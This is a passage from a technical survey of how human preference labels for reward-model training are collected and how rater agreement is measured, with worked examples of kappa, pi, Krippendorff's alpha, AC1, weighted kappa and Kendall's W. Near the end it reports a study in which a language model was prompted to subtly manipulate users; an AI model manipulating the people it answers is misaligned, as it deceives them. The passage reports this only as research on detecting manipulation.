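But raters can also choose a tie to avoid a difficult decision. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) left out the option so that raters would look harder for small differences. Three to five raters labelled each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar labels. In 22% of cases the average rounded to zero because the raters had disagreed, and the researchers excluded those pairs from training. Without a tie option, some of the raters' uncertainty appeared as disagreement between them, which would not be visible in a project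 with only one label per item.

A ranking also can't record a circular preference. A project has to ask about each pair separately to find out how often these occur. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did so with 15 experts on Chinese painting in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Depending on the expert, preferences did not follow a consistent order in between 0.1% and 4.5% of the groups of three paintings. Random choices without ties would produce circular preferences in 25% of groups. A ranking would therefore hide very few circular preferences for raters like these.

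*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports no circles. Ten graphic designers compared images from four image generators, two at a time, with no option to tie, and the researchers calculated a ranking from the six choices for each prompt. The dataset has 3,600 of these sets, which contain 14,400 groups of three images. Even at the most consistent painting expert's rate, the designers would have produced about 14 circles. They may have been more consistent than the painting experts, but they also kept choosing until "their ranking was settled", so some may have corrected circles before the software saved their choices.

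Circles can also arise when no single person has a circular preference. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) built a test set for Chinese reward models with five text responses to each prompt. Five different raters each compared three of the responses. If one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, their combined preferences form a circle. An algorithm looked for these circles and merged the responses in each one into a tied group, repeating until none were left. The final rankings settle about 71% of all possible pairs. Most of the rest are presumably ties, though raters could also discard garbled responses. This method keeps a record that the order was uncertain, which a forced ranking from one rater would not do.

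### Scores and graded pairs

Before settling on best-of-four choices, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters for the 1–10 scores whose drift the previous section described. Scores can hold more information than comparisons, but they made it hard to tell which raters were doing good work. Two good raters often ranked responses similarly but used different parts of the scale, so the researchers had to adjust the scores before comparing them. When most scores were 7 or 8, a rater could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy such as giving nearly everything a 7. In experiments on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores.

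In a graded pair, raters choose the better of two responses and say how strongly they prefer it. In the HelpSteer2-Preference project, raters first scored two responses separately on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose one of seven options, which covered three strengths of preference in each direction and a verdict that neither response was valid. The preference labels had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Some correlation is expected, because a rater who has just given one response a higher score is unlikely to prefer the other. Even so, when the two helpfulness scores were equal, raters showed an overall preference in 45.5% of cases, based on differences that the five-point helpfulness score had missed.

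Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on both kinds of label for the same responses. They tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known winners:

- A model trained to predict the helpfulness scores got 93.0.
- A model trained on the preferences without their strengths got 91.5.
- A model that gave stronger preferences more weight in the loss got 92.7.
- A model that learned the scores first and the weighted preferences second got 93.7.

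Differences of a few tenths of a point on a test of this size could easily be due to chance, so scores and graded preferences did about equally well. The results give some support for keeping a record of how strong each preference is, and for collecting both kinds of label if the budget allows.

Weak preferences may also be less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle and asked some participants to repeat 75 comparisons. Participants chose the same side 74% of the time if they had first called a response much better, and 59% if they had called it slightly better. The percentages imply groups of 46 and 29 comparisons, too few to be sure of the difference. The researchers still used only the strong preferences to test models.

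Zhao and colleagues compared scores and preferences most directly, although for paintings rather than text. The same experts scored 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, compared them in pairs. All five experts who judged a pair agreed 42% of the time when they compared the paintings directly, but only 29% of the time when the researchers converted their scores into wins, losses and ties for the same pairs. The experts used the scale so differently that their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, even though they had all studied reference paintings for each level. Comparisons reduced this problem but didn't show whether a painting was good in absolute terms, so the researchers used paintings with closely matching scores to set the scale. Since the comparisons came second, familiarity with the paintings may also have improved agreement.

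The comparisons took about 108 hours of the experts' time, or roughly seven hours each, while the scores took about seven hours, or half an hour each. A ranking from one expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. A ranking from three experts' scores, which took less than an hour and a half in total, had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all five. Scores therefore look like the better use of time, though the calculation favours them because three of the five experts resemble the full group more than one does. The balance could also be different for text, where reading takes up more of the work. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 18,750 scores for text responses, along with strong and weak preferences between pairs, which could help researchers test this.

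## Correcting raw agreement for chance

Raters who pick at random agree more often when choosing between two responses than among four, so raw agreement of 70% is modest for pairs but much stronger for best-of-four choices. To make such figures comparable, statisticians subtract the agreement expected by chance.

Call raw agreement Po and chance agreement Pe, both written as proportions. The raters could have exceeded chance by at most 1 − Pe, and they did exceed it by Po − Pe. Dividing what they achieved by what they could have achieved gives

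coefficient = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. At 70% raw agreement, it is 0.40 for pairs and 0.60 for sets of four.

Pe is the agreement expected between hypothetical raters who assign labels without looking at the responses. It can't be observed, so calculating it requires an assumption about how often these raters would use each label. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, shows that the best-known coefficients use the formula above, or a close variant, but differ in this assumption.

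### One table through the coefficients

Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of responses and can call any pair a tie. Rater 2 calls three times as many ties as Rater 1.

| | Rater 2: first | Rater 2: second | Rater 2: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: first | 30 | 4 | 11 | 45 |
| Rater 1: second | 4 | 30 | 11 | 45 |
| Rater 1: tie | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 35 | 35 | 30 | 100 |

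They gave the same label to 30 + 30 + 8 pairs, so Po is 0.68.

Bennett's S (1954), also called the Brennan-Prediger coefficient, assumes that imaginary raters use every label equally often, so Pe is 1/3 with three labels.

Cohen's kappa, from 1960, assumes that each imaginary rater labels at random but with the same label frequencies as the real one. The chance that both say "first" is 0.45 × 0.35, the chance that both say "second" is the same, and the chance that both say "tie" is 0.10 × 0.30. The total chance agreement is 0.345.

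Scott's pi (1955) pools the two raters' labels and gives both imaginary raters the pooled frequencies, here 40%, 40% and 20%. Pe is then 0.40² + 0.40² + 0.20² = 0.36.

Krippendorff's alpha also uses the pooled labels, but it is based on drawing two of the 200 labels without putting the first one back. This makes a match slightly less likely, and the difference disappears as the number of labels grows. This is the nominal version of alpha, for unordered labels. Other versions give partial credit for near misses.

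| Coefficient | Pe | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bennett's S | 0.333 | 0.520 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.345 | 0.511 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.357 | 0.503 |
| Scott's pi | 0.360 | 0.500 |

Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, extends the calculation to more than two raters by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If two of three raters prefer the first response and one prefers the second, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the item scores 1/3. Pe is calculated from the pooled frequencies, so Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi and not Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio blame Fleiss' choice of name for much later confusion. The "kappa" that papers report for a large group of raters is often a version of pi.

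Kappa and pi differ in this example because the raters used ties differently. Kappa includes that difference in Pe, which partly offsets the resulting disagreement, whereas pi counts it in full as disagreement. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooled frequencies for a project that gives most items to a single rater, because the project needs to know whether another rater would have given the same label, and a rater's habits affect the answer. Preference datasets are usually of this kind, which is a reason to prefer Fleiss' kappa or alpha. In practice the choice rarely matters much. When Artstein and Poesio compared alpha with a version that used individual frequencies, in a study with 18 raters, the values never differed beyond the third decimal place.

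A more serious weakness of Bennett's S is that adding a label nobody uses raises it. With two labels, raters who agree on 70% of pairs score 0.40. If the project adds a button for "neither response is valid" and nobody presses it, Pe falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the same ratings score 0.55. The pooled coefficients don't change, because an unused label has a frequency of zero.

### Randomised positions and ties

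Chance agreement (Pe) is easier to predict for preference labels than for most other labels, because "first" and "second" describe only the order of the responses. If software randomizes that order, a rater who judges the responses on their merits will pick the first of two about half of the time, and Pe will be close to 1/2. With four responses, it will be close to 1/4. A modest bias toward one position changes Pe only slightly. If both raters pick the first of two responses 60% of the time, Pe is 0.52. If both pick the first of four 40% of the time and each of the others 20%, Pe is 0.28.

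Some projects show each rater the responses in a different order. These projects have to compare the responses that raters chose, not their positions. A shared habit of picking the first response then lowers raw agreement, because the first response can differ between raters.

Chance agreement can be very different if the labels record which model wrote the preferred response instead of its position. Suppose two raters each prefer the new policy's response to the old policy's 90% of the time, but their exceptions are unrelated. They agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the pairs. When the labels are "first" and "second", Pe is 0.50 and the coefficient is 0.64. When the labels are "new" and "old", Pe is 0.82 and the coefficient is 0. Both results are correct, because the raters agree that the new policy is generally better but agree only by chance on when it is worse. A reward model has to learn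 the general preference as well as the exceptions, so calculating by position seems more suitable for training data.

A tie option affects chance agreement because shuffling the order of the two responses does not change how often raters choose a tie. If a share t of all labels are ties and the rest split evenly between the two responses, pooled chance agreement is t² + (1 − t)²/2.

| Share of ties | Chance agreement |
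|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 26% | 34% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 60% | 44% |
| 80% | 66% |

The third row uses the share of ties reported for the MultiPref dataset. With that share of ties, a project that still assumed Pe was 1/2 would understate its raters' chance-corrected agreement.

Some projects leave out ties before calculating agreement. In the invented table, both raters picked a winner in 68 pairs and picked the same one in 60 of them. Without the ties, raw agreement rises from 68% to 88%, and the coefficient rises from about 0.50 to 0.76. These higher figures measure how well the raters agree when both see a difference, but the omitted pairs are probably the closest ones.

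### When one label dominates

The usual criticism of kappa is that it can be near zero even when raters almost always agree, if nearly all the labels are the same. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provides an extreme example. Its benchmark tests whether an AI assistant applies a remembered preference only when it suits the situation. Two people checked 400 of the situations, and one question was whether the user's request was natural and answerable. One person said yes 397 times and the other 394 times, and they never rejected the same request. They therefore agreed on 391 of the 400, or 97.75%. Given how often each person said yes, the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, which makes kappa −0.010.

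The same two people also judged whether the preference should guide the answer. They agreed on 99.25% of those labels, only 1.5 percentage points more, yet kappa was 0.985. Lu and colleagues had designed the situations so that the preference applied in about half of them, which kept Pe near 1/2. On a third question, both people said yes every time, so Pe was 1 and kappa was undefined because the formula divided zero by zero.

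The two people agreed 97.75% of the time but scored below zero because they never rejected the same situation. If one had rejected three situations at random and the other six, they would have agreed about as often. Artstein makes the same point with a task that requires marking about 200 of the 19,000 words in a text. Two people who marked entirely different sets of 200 would still agree on 98% of the words.

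Artstein and Poesio accept that most labels in such a dataset may be right, since even indiscriminate labelling will usually be correct if 95% of items belong in one category. They still defend the low coefficient because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and only the rare category tests that ability.

In a less extreme example, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026, *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*) paid 46 contractors to judge documents found by search systems. One yes-or-no question was whether a document fully resolved the query, with nothing important left to add. Only 11.8% of the answers were yes. Kappa was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, a coefficient designed to be less sensitive to dominant labels, was 0.846.

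Both values imply raw agreement of about 88%. When two raters use a yes-or-no label equally often, kappa equals how often one rater says yes when the other does, minus how often one says yes when the other says no. Here those rates work out to about 48% and 7%. If one contractor thought a document was complete, a second was about as likely to disagree as to agree. Most of the 88% came from documents that both considered incomplete.

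Schmidt and colleagues also compared contractors on which of two lists of search results their grades favoured. Pairs of contractors agreed 72.1% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.421. Raw agreement was about 16 percentage points lower than on the question about completeness, but kappa was almost the same.

Kappa on rare labels is also imprecise. In the *PairPref* check, kappa would have risen from −0.01 to 0.21 if one of the two people's rejections had fallen on the same situation. Researchers should be wary of drawing any conclusion from a figure that one item can change so much.

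### What AC1 assumes

The statistician Kilem Gwet thought that kappa starts from the wrong idea of chance. As *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2023) recounts, he objected that kappa calculates Pe from all the labels, as if raters had assigned every one of them at random. In his view raters guess only some of the time. For a yes-or-no label with a pooled share p of yes answers, AC1 uses

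Pe = 2p(1 − p) = ½ × 4p(1 − p)

The ½ is the probability that two random guesses match. The other factor, 4p(1 − p), is a proxy for how often raters guess. It is 1 when the answers split evenly and approaches 0 when nearly all are the same. With k labels, the formula becomes the sum of p(1 − p) over all the labels, divided by k − 1.

When labels are balanced, AC1 has the same Pe as Bennett's S and Scott's pi, so using it instead makes no difference for position-randomised choices without ties. In the invented table, AC1 is 0.53, close to the other coefficients. When one label dominates, AC1 and kappa diverge because Pe approaches 0 under AC1 but 1 under kappa. For the *PairPref* labels that gave a kappa of −0.01, AC1 would be 0.98.

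AC1's weak point is its assumption that lopsided answers mean little guessing. Suppose two raters each flag 10% of responses at random, without reading them. They agree on 82% of the items. Scott's pi is 0, as it should be for labels that have nothing to do with the responses, but AC1 is 0.78. If both raters save effort by never flagging anything, AC1 is 1. Menzner and Leidner (2026) note in *Multi-Label Agreement* that Bennett's S has the same flaw with skewed labels. They also cite Vach and Gerke's argument that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being estimated rather than repairing the estimate.

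Others do not see the low kappa as a paradox. Kraemer and colleagues argued in 2002 that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the things being judged are nearly all alike. In simulations cited by Menzner and Leidner, AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than kappa did, but this stability is of limited use if careless raters can get a high AC1.

The two coefficients can diverge even when the imbalance is moderate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people labelled 120 records of AI agents at work. On one question they agreed 74.2% of the time, and about three-quarters of their answers were yes. Kappa was 0.306 and AC1 was 0.595. The researchers had decided before the study to report both, so they couldn't choose the higher one afterwards. Menzner and Leidner recommend doing this, and also publishing raw agreement and the frequency of each label.

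### Safety flags

In RLHF, the dominant-label problem mainly affects yes-or-no questions about single responses, such as whether a response is harmful. If the policy rarely produces harmful responses, nearly every answer will be no. A project can balance the labels "first" and "second" in comparisons by shuffling the order of the responses, but it can't balance "harmful" and "harmless" this way.

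Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found this pattern with language models as the raters in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They tested whether each model gave the same verdict on a reply after translation into other languages. Replies to requests for advice or automated decisions almost never contained refusals, and one model's verdicts on whether these replies were refusals matched 99.89% of the time, with an alpha of 0.00. Refusals were common in replies to violent or criminal requests, and there the same model's verdicts matched 95.97% of the time, with an alpha of 0.91. The second result is much better evidence that the model could recognise a refusal, because its alpha is far higher even though its raw agreement is lower.

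Rare flags also need far more shared items. Krippendorff advises including enough items for each label to produce at least five matches by chance. If two raters each apply a label to a share p of n items, the expected number of chance matches is n × p². A label used half the time therefore needs 20 items and one used a quarter of the time needs 80, but a flag used 2% of the time needs 12,500.

A project can reduce the problem by filling part of its overlap set with responses that are likely to be harmful. The coefficient then applies to that selected set, which may be easier or harder to rate than ordinary work. Reporting how often a second rater confirms a flag is also useful, because that rate is meaningful without a model of chance.

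### Verbal bands and thresholds

Many papers describe their coefficients with words that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. These bands became popular in medical research. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide.

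Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. He works in content analysis, where researchers sort texts into categories and draw conclusions from the counts. In 1980 he suggested relying on values above 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80. An influential 1996 article by Jean Carletta brought these thresholds into computational linguistics. Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff was very cautious about the 0.67 boundary, and by 2004 considered even 0.80 "a pretty low standard".

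The raw agreement needed to reach each threshold depends on the task. The last column is for a flag that each rater uses on 5% of items.

| Threshold | Better of two | Best of four | Rare flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 (start of "moderate") | 70.5% | 55.8% | 94.4% |
| 0.61 (start of "substantial") | 80.5% | 70.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.67 (Krippendorff, tentative) | 83.5% | 75.3% | 96.9% |
| 0.80 (Krippendorff, reliable) | 90.0% | 85.0% | 98.1% |

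The Landis and Koch labels don't carry over from one coefficient to another. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test of video models, reports 91% raw agreement on its quality checks and an AC1 of 0.879, which it places between "substantial" and "near-perfect". If the checkers had only two labels to choose from, those figures imply a pooled kappa between about 0.55 and 0.72, or "moderate" to "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying the bands to AC1 for this reason. Even with the right coefficient, a confidence interval can span two bands. The 95% interval for the kappa of 0.421 on search results ran from 0.335 to 0.505, or from "fair" to "moderate".

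An agreement threshold can be useful as a rule fixed in advance, for example to decide when instructions need rewriting, but it can't show that labels are good enough to train a reward model. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which learning algorithms coped with very noisy labels when the errors had no pattern, but did badly with highly reliable labels when they could learn a pattern in the remaining disagreements.

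Krippendorff's 0.80 threshold is also hard to meet for preference labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two raters who choose independently reach it only if each prefers the stronger response about 95% of the time. Careful raters who share the same criteria would fall short on any dataset of mostly close pairs.

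## Agreement statistics for graded preferences and rankings

The coefficients in the previous section treat every mismatch as equally serious, which discards information when raters grade a preference or rank several responses. An ordinal statistic counts a small difference between raters' grades or ranks as less disagreement than a large one.

### Weighted kappa

Suppose two raters grade five pairs of responses from −3 to +3. A positive grade favours the first response, a negative grade favours the second, and 0 is a tie.

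| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | +2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | +2 | −1 | 3 | 9 |

The raters favour the same response in four of the five pairs (80%) but give the same grade in only one (20%). Chance would also produce identical grades 20% of the time, given how often each rater used each grade, so Cohen's kappa is 0. Kappa would still be 0 if Rater 2 had graded the last pair +1, even though the raters would then have agreed on every winner and never differed by more than one step.

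Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, takes the size of each disagreement into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − [ Σ w(i, j) · O(i, j) ] / [ Σ w(i, j) · E(i, j) ]

O(i, j) is the share of items that Rater 1 graded i and Rater 2 graded j. E(i, j) is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater used each grade. The weight w(i, j) is 0 for identical grades and grows with the disagreement. Linear weights use the gap between the grades, and quadratic weights use the squared gap. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) also divides each squared gap by the largest one possible, but the divisor cancels, so kappa is the same.

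In the example, the average squared gap is 12/5, or 2.4. The average expected by chance comes from matching each of Rater 1's five grades with each of Rater 2's. These 25 squared gaps average 5.76, so quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 2.4/5.76, or 0.58. With a grade of +1 for the last pair, kappa would have been 0.85.

| What counts as disagreement | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Any difference in grade, all equal | 0.00 |
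| The gap (linear weights) | 0.38 |
| The squared gap (quadratic weights) | 0.58 |
| Only a difference in direction | 0.62 |

The last pair counts the same as each of the other three mismatches in unweighted kappa, but it makes up half of the total disagreement with linear weights and three-quarters with quadratic weights. The coefficient rises as the weights put more emphasis on wide gaps because these raters had far fewer of them than would be expected by chance.

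The numbering of the grades also affects quadratic kappa. HelpSteer2-Preference had no option to tie, so "slightly better" and "slightly worse" were adjacent on its scale. If the raters in the example had used such a scale, with its six grades numbered 1 to 6, the last pair would be only two steps apart and quadratic kappa would be 0.53.

No statistical rule determines the weights. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018) calls the choice "completely subjective" and warns that it can change the level of agreement. It describes how Italy's research evaluation agency compared reviewers' grades of academic papers using both linear weights and its own set. In the agency's set, a two-category gap had a weight of 0.5 between the first and third categories but 0.2 between the second and fourth. A project that chooses its weights after seeing the results can choose those that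 make agreement look better, so it should either set them beforehand or publish results for several sets. *Do we need to answer that question?* (2026), a study of questions in dialogue, for example, reports unweighted, linear and quadratic kappa together with alpha.

*Functional Correlations in the Pursuit of Performance Assessment of Classifiers* (2019) traces quadratic weights to a 1973 paper by Fleiss and Cohen and notes their close link to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Quadratic kappa equals the correlation if two raters have the same average grade and the same spread of grades, and is closer to zero otherwise. In the example, the correlation is 0.62 and quadratic kappa is 0.58.

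Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, argue that accuracy and correlation can overstate agreement because they make no allowance for chance. This is true of accuracy, but correlation needs no such allowance because it averages zero between independent raters. The better objection to correlation is that it ignores constant differences between raters. If one rater always scores responses one point higher than another, their correlation is 1 even though they never give the same score.

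### Krippendorff's ordinal alpha

Weighted kappa was designed for two raters, and projects have extended it to larger groups in several ways. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which has three raters, calculates it for each pair and averages the results. *Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020) averages the observed and chance agreement over all pairs before calculating a single coefficient. *TripleGrader* (2026), a web tool for grading annotations from 0 to 10, uses a version with quadratic weights that allows a different number of raters for each item and is, according to its developers, close to Krippendorff's alpha.

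Alpha is usually the more convenient choice for preference data, because it accepts any number of raters and allows for missing labels, which the next section covers. Its general form is

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, the average squared distance between labels that different raters gave the same item. De is the expected disagreement, the average squared distance between any two labels in the dataset. An alpha of 0 again means agreement at the level of chance. *EDA* (2019), a paper on labelling dialogue acts (the purposes of utterances in a conversation), mistakenly takes it to mean no agreement on any label. But in the example above, nominal alpha is 0 even though the raters gave the fourth pair the same grade.

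Nominal alpha counts every mismatch as a distance of 1, and interval alpha uses the numerical gap between grades. Ordinal alpha measures how many labels lie between two grades:

distance(c, k) = (number of labels from grade c to grade k, inclusive) − (number at c + number at k) / 2

The two raters in the example gave ten labels in total: one −2, four −1s, one +1, three +2s and one +3. The distance from +2 to +3 is 3 + 1 − 4/2, or 2. The distance from −1 to +2 is 4 + 1 + 3 − 7/2, or 4.5. You can also get these distances by sorting all ten labels, giving equal labels the average of their positions, and subtracting the lower position from the higher.

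Averaging the squared distances for the five pairs gives a Do of 6.9. De is 16.8, so ordinal alpha is 0.59. Interval alpha is 0.62, and most of its difference from quadratic kappa comes from a correction for small samples, which matters with only ten labels.

Ordinal alpha does not assume that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "much better". The distance between two grades depends on how often raters use them and the grades between them. An unused grade adds no distance, so removing the tie option from the example would not change the result. But the same pair of labels can be further apart in one dataset than in another.

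The three labels "first", "tie" and "second" also have an order, and Haldar and Hockenmaier used ordinal alpha for verdicts of this kind. If raters choose "first" and "second" equally often, the formula puts a tie exactly halfway between them. Alpha squares the distances, so when one rater picks a winner and the other calls a tie, the disagreement then counts a quarter as much as one about which response won. In the previous section's table of 100 pairs, most mismatches involved a tie, so ordinal alpha is 0.65, compared with 0.50 for nominal alpha.

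Published agreement figures are often higher when the statistic takes the order of the labels into account. *The FRENK Datasets of Socially Unacceptable Discourse in Slovene and English* (2019) compares professional labels for online comments with the most common label from other annotators. Alpha was 0.731 with the types of comment treated as unordered and 0.795 with them treated as a numerical scale. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, three people scored a university chatbot's answers for correctness from 0 to 2. They were unanimous on only 55.8% of answers, but many of the splits were between 1 and 2. Ordinal alpha was 0.687, and Fleiss' kappa was lower because it gave no credit for adjacent scores.

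But an ordinal statistic can also be lower than a nominal one. Suppose two raters pick the same winner in 40 of 100 pairs, both call a tie in another 40, and pick opposite winners in the remaining 20. Nominal alpha is 0.70, but ordinal alpha is only 0.34 because every disagreement is as wide as possible.

### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Now suppose three raters rank four responses, A to D, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

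| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of ranks | 4 | 5 | 10 | 11 |

As in the example in the first section, Raters 1 and 2 disagree about the best response but put five of the six pairs of responses in the same order. Kendall's tau is based on this count:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

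If two raters rank four responses and agree on the order of five of the six pairs, Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Without ties, it equals the chance-corrected agreement on pairs, with chance agreement set at 1/2.

Spearman's rho is based on how far each response moves between the two rankings. If d is the difference between a response's two ranks and n is the number of responses,

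rho = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

A and B each move by one place, so the sum of squared rank differences, Σ d², is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.80. Rho is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, and it too averages 0 for unrelated rankings.

Rho gives extra weight to long moves because it squares the differences in rank. For example, moving A from first to last in the ranking A, B, C, D reverses three pairs, and so does flipping the order of the bottom three to get A, D, C, B. Tau is 0 in both cases. Rho is −0.2 in the first, where A moves three places, and +0.2 in the second, where no response moves more than two.

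Tau and rho can differ for the same rankings. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges' verdicts with human rankings of reports on charts. For one judge and dataset, tau averaged 0.40 and rho 0.53. A reader who compared tau from one project with rho from another could mistake a gap of that size for a difference between raters.

Some projects, such as InstructGPT, let raters tie responses in a ranking. Tied responses each get the average of the ranks they would have occupied, and rho is the correlation between the resulting ranks. Tau-b is a version of tau that adjusts the denominator for ties.

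### Kendall's W and chance

Kendall's W summarises the agreement of a whole group of raters in one number. If m raters rank n responses and Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks for response i,

W = 12 · Σ (Rᵢ − average R)² / [ m²(n³ − n) ]

When raters agree, some responses get low ranks from everyone and others get high ones, so the rank sums are far apart. In the example the sums are 4, 5, 10 and 11, and their average is 7.5. The squared differences from the average add up to 37, so W is 12 × 37 / (9 × 60), or 0.82.

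W ranges from 0 to 1, but 0 is not its value at chance. If the rankings have no ties, W equals the average rho over all m² combinations of one rater with another, including each rater with themselves. Those self-comparisons always have a rho of 1. In the example, rho is 0.8 for Raters 1 and 2, 0.8 for Raters 1 and 3, and 0.6 for Raters 2 and 3. Each of these counts twice, once in each order, and together with the three self-comparisons they give

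W = [ 3 × 1 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6) ] / 9 = 0.82

For independent raters, rho between different people averages 0, leaving only the m self-comparisons out of m² combinations. W therefore averages 1/m. To remove the self-comparisons, convert W to the mean rho between different raters:

mean rho = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

This averages 0 for independent raters. In the example it is (3 × 0.822 − 1)/2, or 0.73. The conversion matters most with few raters, as it does for a W of 0.60:

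| Raters | Average W at chance | Mean rho when W is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

Gan and colleagues report W values between 0.51 and 0.65 for their four raters. Four independent raters would average 0.25, although the paper describes a W of 0 as "no agreement beyond chance". The mean rho was between 0.35 and 0.53, which still suggests agreement but looks less impressive. Because each ranking covered only five reports, chance would typically move W about 0.15 above or below 0.25.

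The way the researchers chose the reports probably raised agreement too. They picked reports at evenly spaced points between an AI judge's lowest and highest scores, whereas responses from a single policy are often much closer in quality. They had also discussed a practice set with the raters, and they asked anyone whose choices formed a circle to redo that set of comparisons.

For the Chinese paintings in the third section, Zhao and colleagues report a W of 0.795 when they built each expert's ranking from pairwise preferences and 0.697 when they used scores. With five experts per painting, these values correspond to a mean rho of about 0.74 and 0.62. Agreement was therefore about 20% higher with preferences when measured by mean rho, and 14% higher when measured by W. Preferences had the higher W in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and artistic quality. They also produced higher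 agreement in tests that equalised the number of judgements.

Ties may explain part of this gap. An expert who scores 50 paintings from 1 to 5 will give many of them the same score, which lowers W unless the calculation corrects for ties. Ties also make the conversion from W to mean rho approximate. Agreement was again higher for preferences (average rho 0.836) than for scores (0.757) in split-half tests, in which the researchers repeatedly divided the five experts into two groups and compared the groups' rankings.

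### When alpha and mean rho are the same

For full rankings without ties, ordinal alpha and mean rho are almost the same statistic. Every rater who ranks four responses uses each rank exactly once, so all four ranks are equally common in the dataset. This makes the ordinal distance between neighbouring ranks constant, so alpha can be computed from the plain difference in ranks.

Two ranks drawn at random, with replacement, from 1 to 4 have an average squared difference of 2.5. The observed disagreement for two raters is Σ d²/4, the average over the four responses. Leaving aside the small-sample correction, this gives

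alpha = 1 − (Σ d² / 4) / 2.5 = 1 − Σ d² / 10

With four responses, n(n² − 1) is 60, so the formula for rho also becomes 1 − Σ d²/10. The two formulas still match after averaging over more raters or prompts.

Alpha's small-sample correction adds (1 − mean rho)/N to mean rho, where N is the total number of ranks. In the example, three raters give 12 ranks, so alpha is 0.76 compared with a mean rho of 0.73. If two raters each ranked four responses to 100 prompts, N would be 800 and the difference would be negligible. This relationship doesn't hold when there are ties, because some ranks are then more common than others.

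### Single choices and rankings of the same responses

Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) compare single choices and rankings on real responses in *But what is your honest answer?*. They recruited people through the online research platform Prolific to judge three AI responses to each of 130 questions. One response came from an ordinary prompt, another from a prompt that encouraged subtle manipulation, and the third from the manipulative prompt after the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest. Three people judged each question, and each named the most and least manipulative responses, which gave a full ranking of the three.

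Alpha for the single-choice answers was between −0.03 and 0.04, so agreement was close to chance. Alpha for the full ranking was 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.27. The ranking might seem to reveal agreement that the separate choices hid.

The researchers give a different explanation for the values near zero. People rated the manipulative prompt's response as more manipulative than the ordinary prompt's 72% of the time. Two people who each did so independently at that rate would agree on 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60%, of questions, and the observed agreement was 59%. As with the labels "new" and "old" in the previous section, the general tendency raised chance agreement, and there was little agreement beyond chance on individual questions.

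The ranking statistic does not remove that tendency. Alpha for a ranking counts a shared tendency to rank one kind of response as more manipulative as agreement, because ranks 1 to 3 are equally common whichever prompt produced the responses. If people also ranked the manipulative response above the altered one 72% of the time, saw no general difference between the altered response and the third one, and otherwise ranked independently, the mean rho would be about 0.15, which is most of the reported 0.20.

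The researchers later dropped four categories of manipulation in which the responses were hard to tell apart. In the nine that remained, the tendency was 77%, and the same calculation predicts an alpha of 0.22, compared with the reported 0.23. The rise from near zero to 0.20 therefore seems to come mainly from a change in what counts as chance rather than from the extra detail in a ranking.

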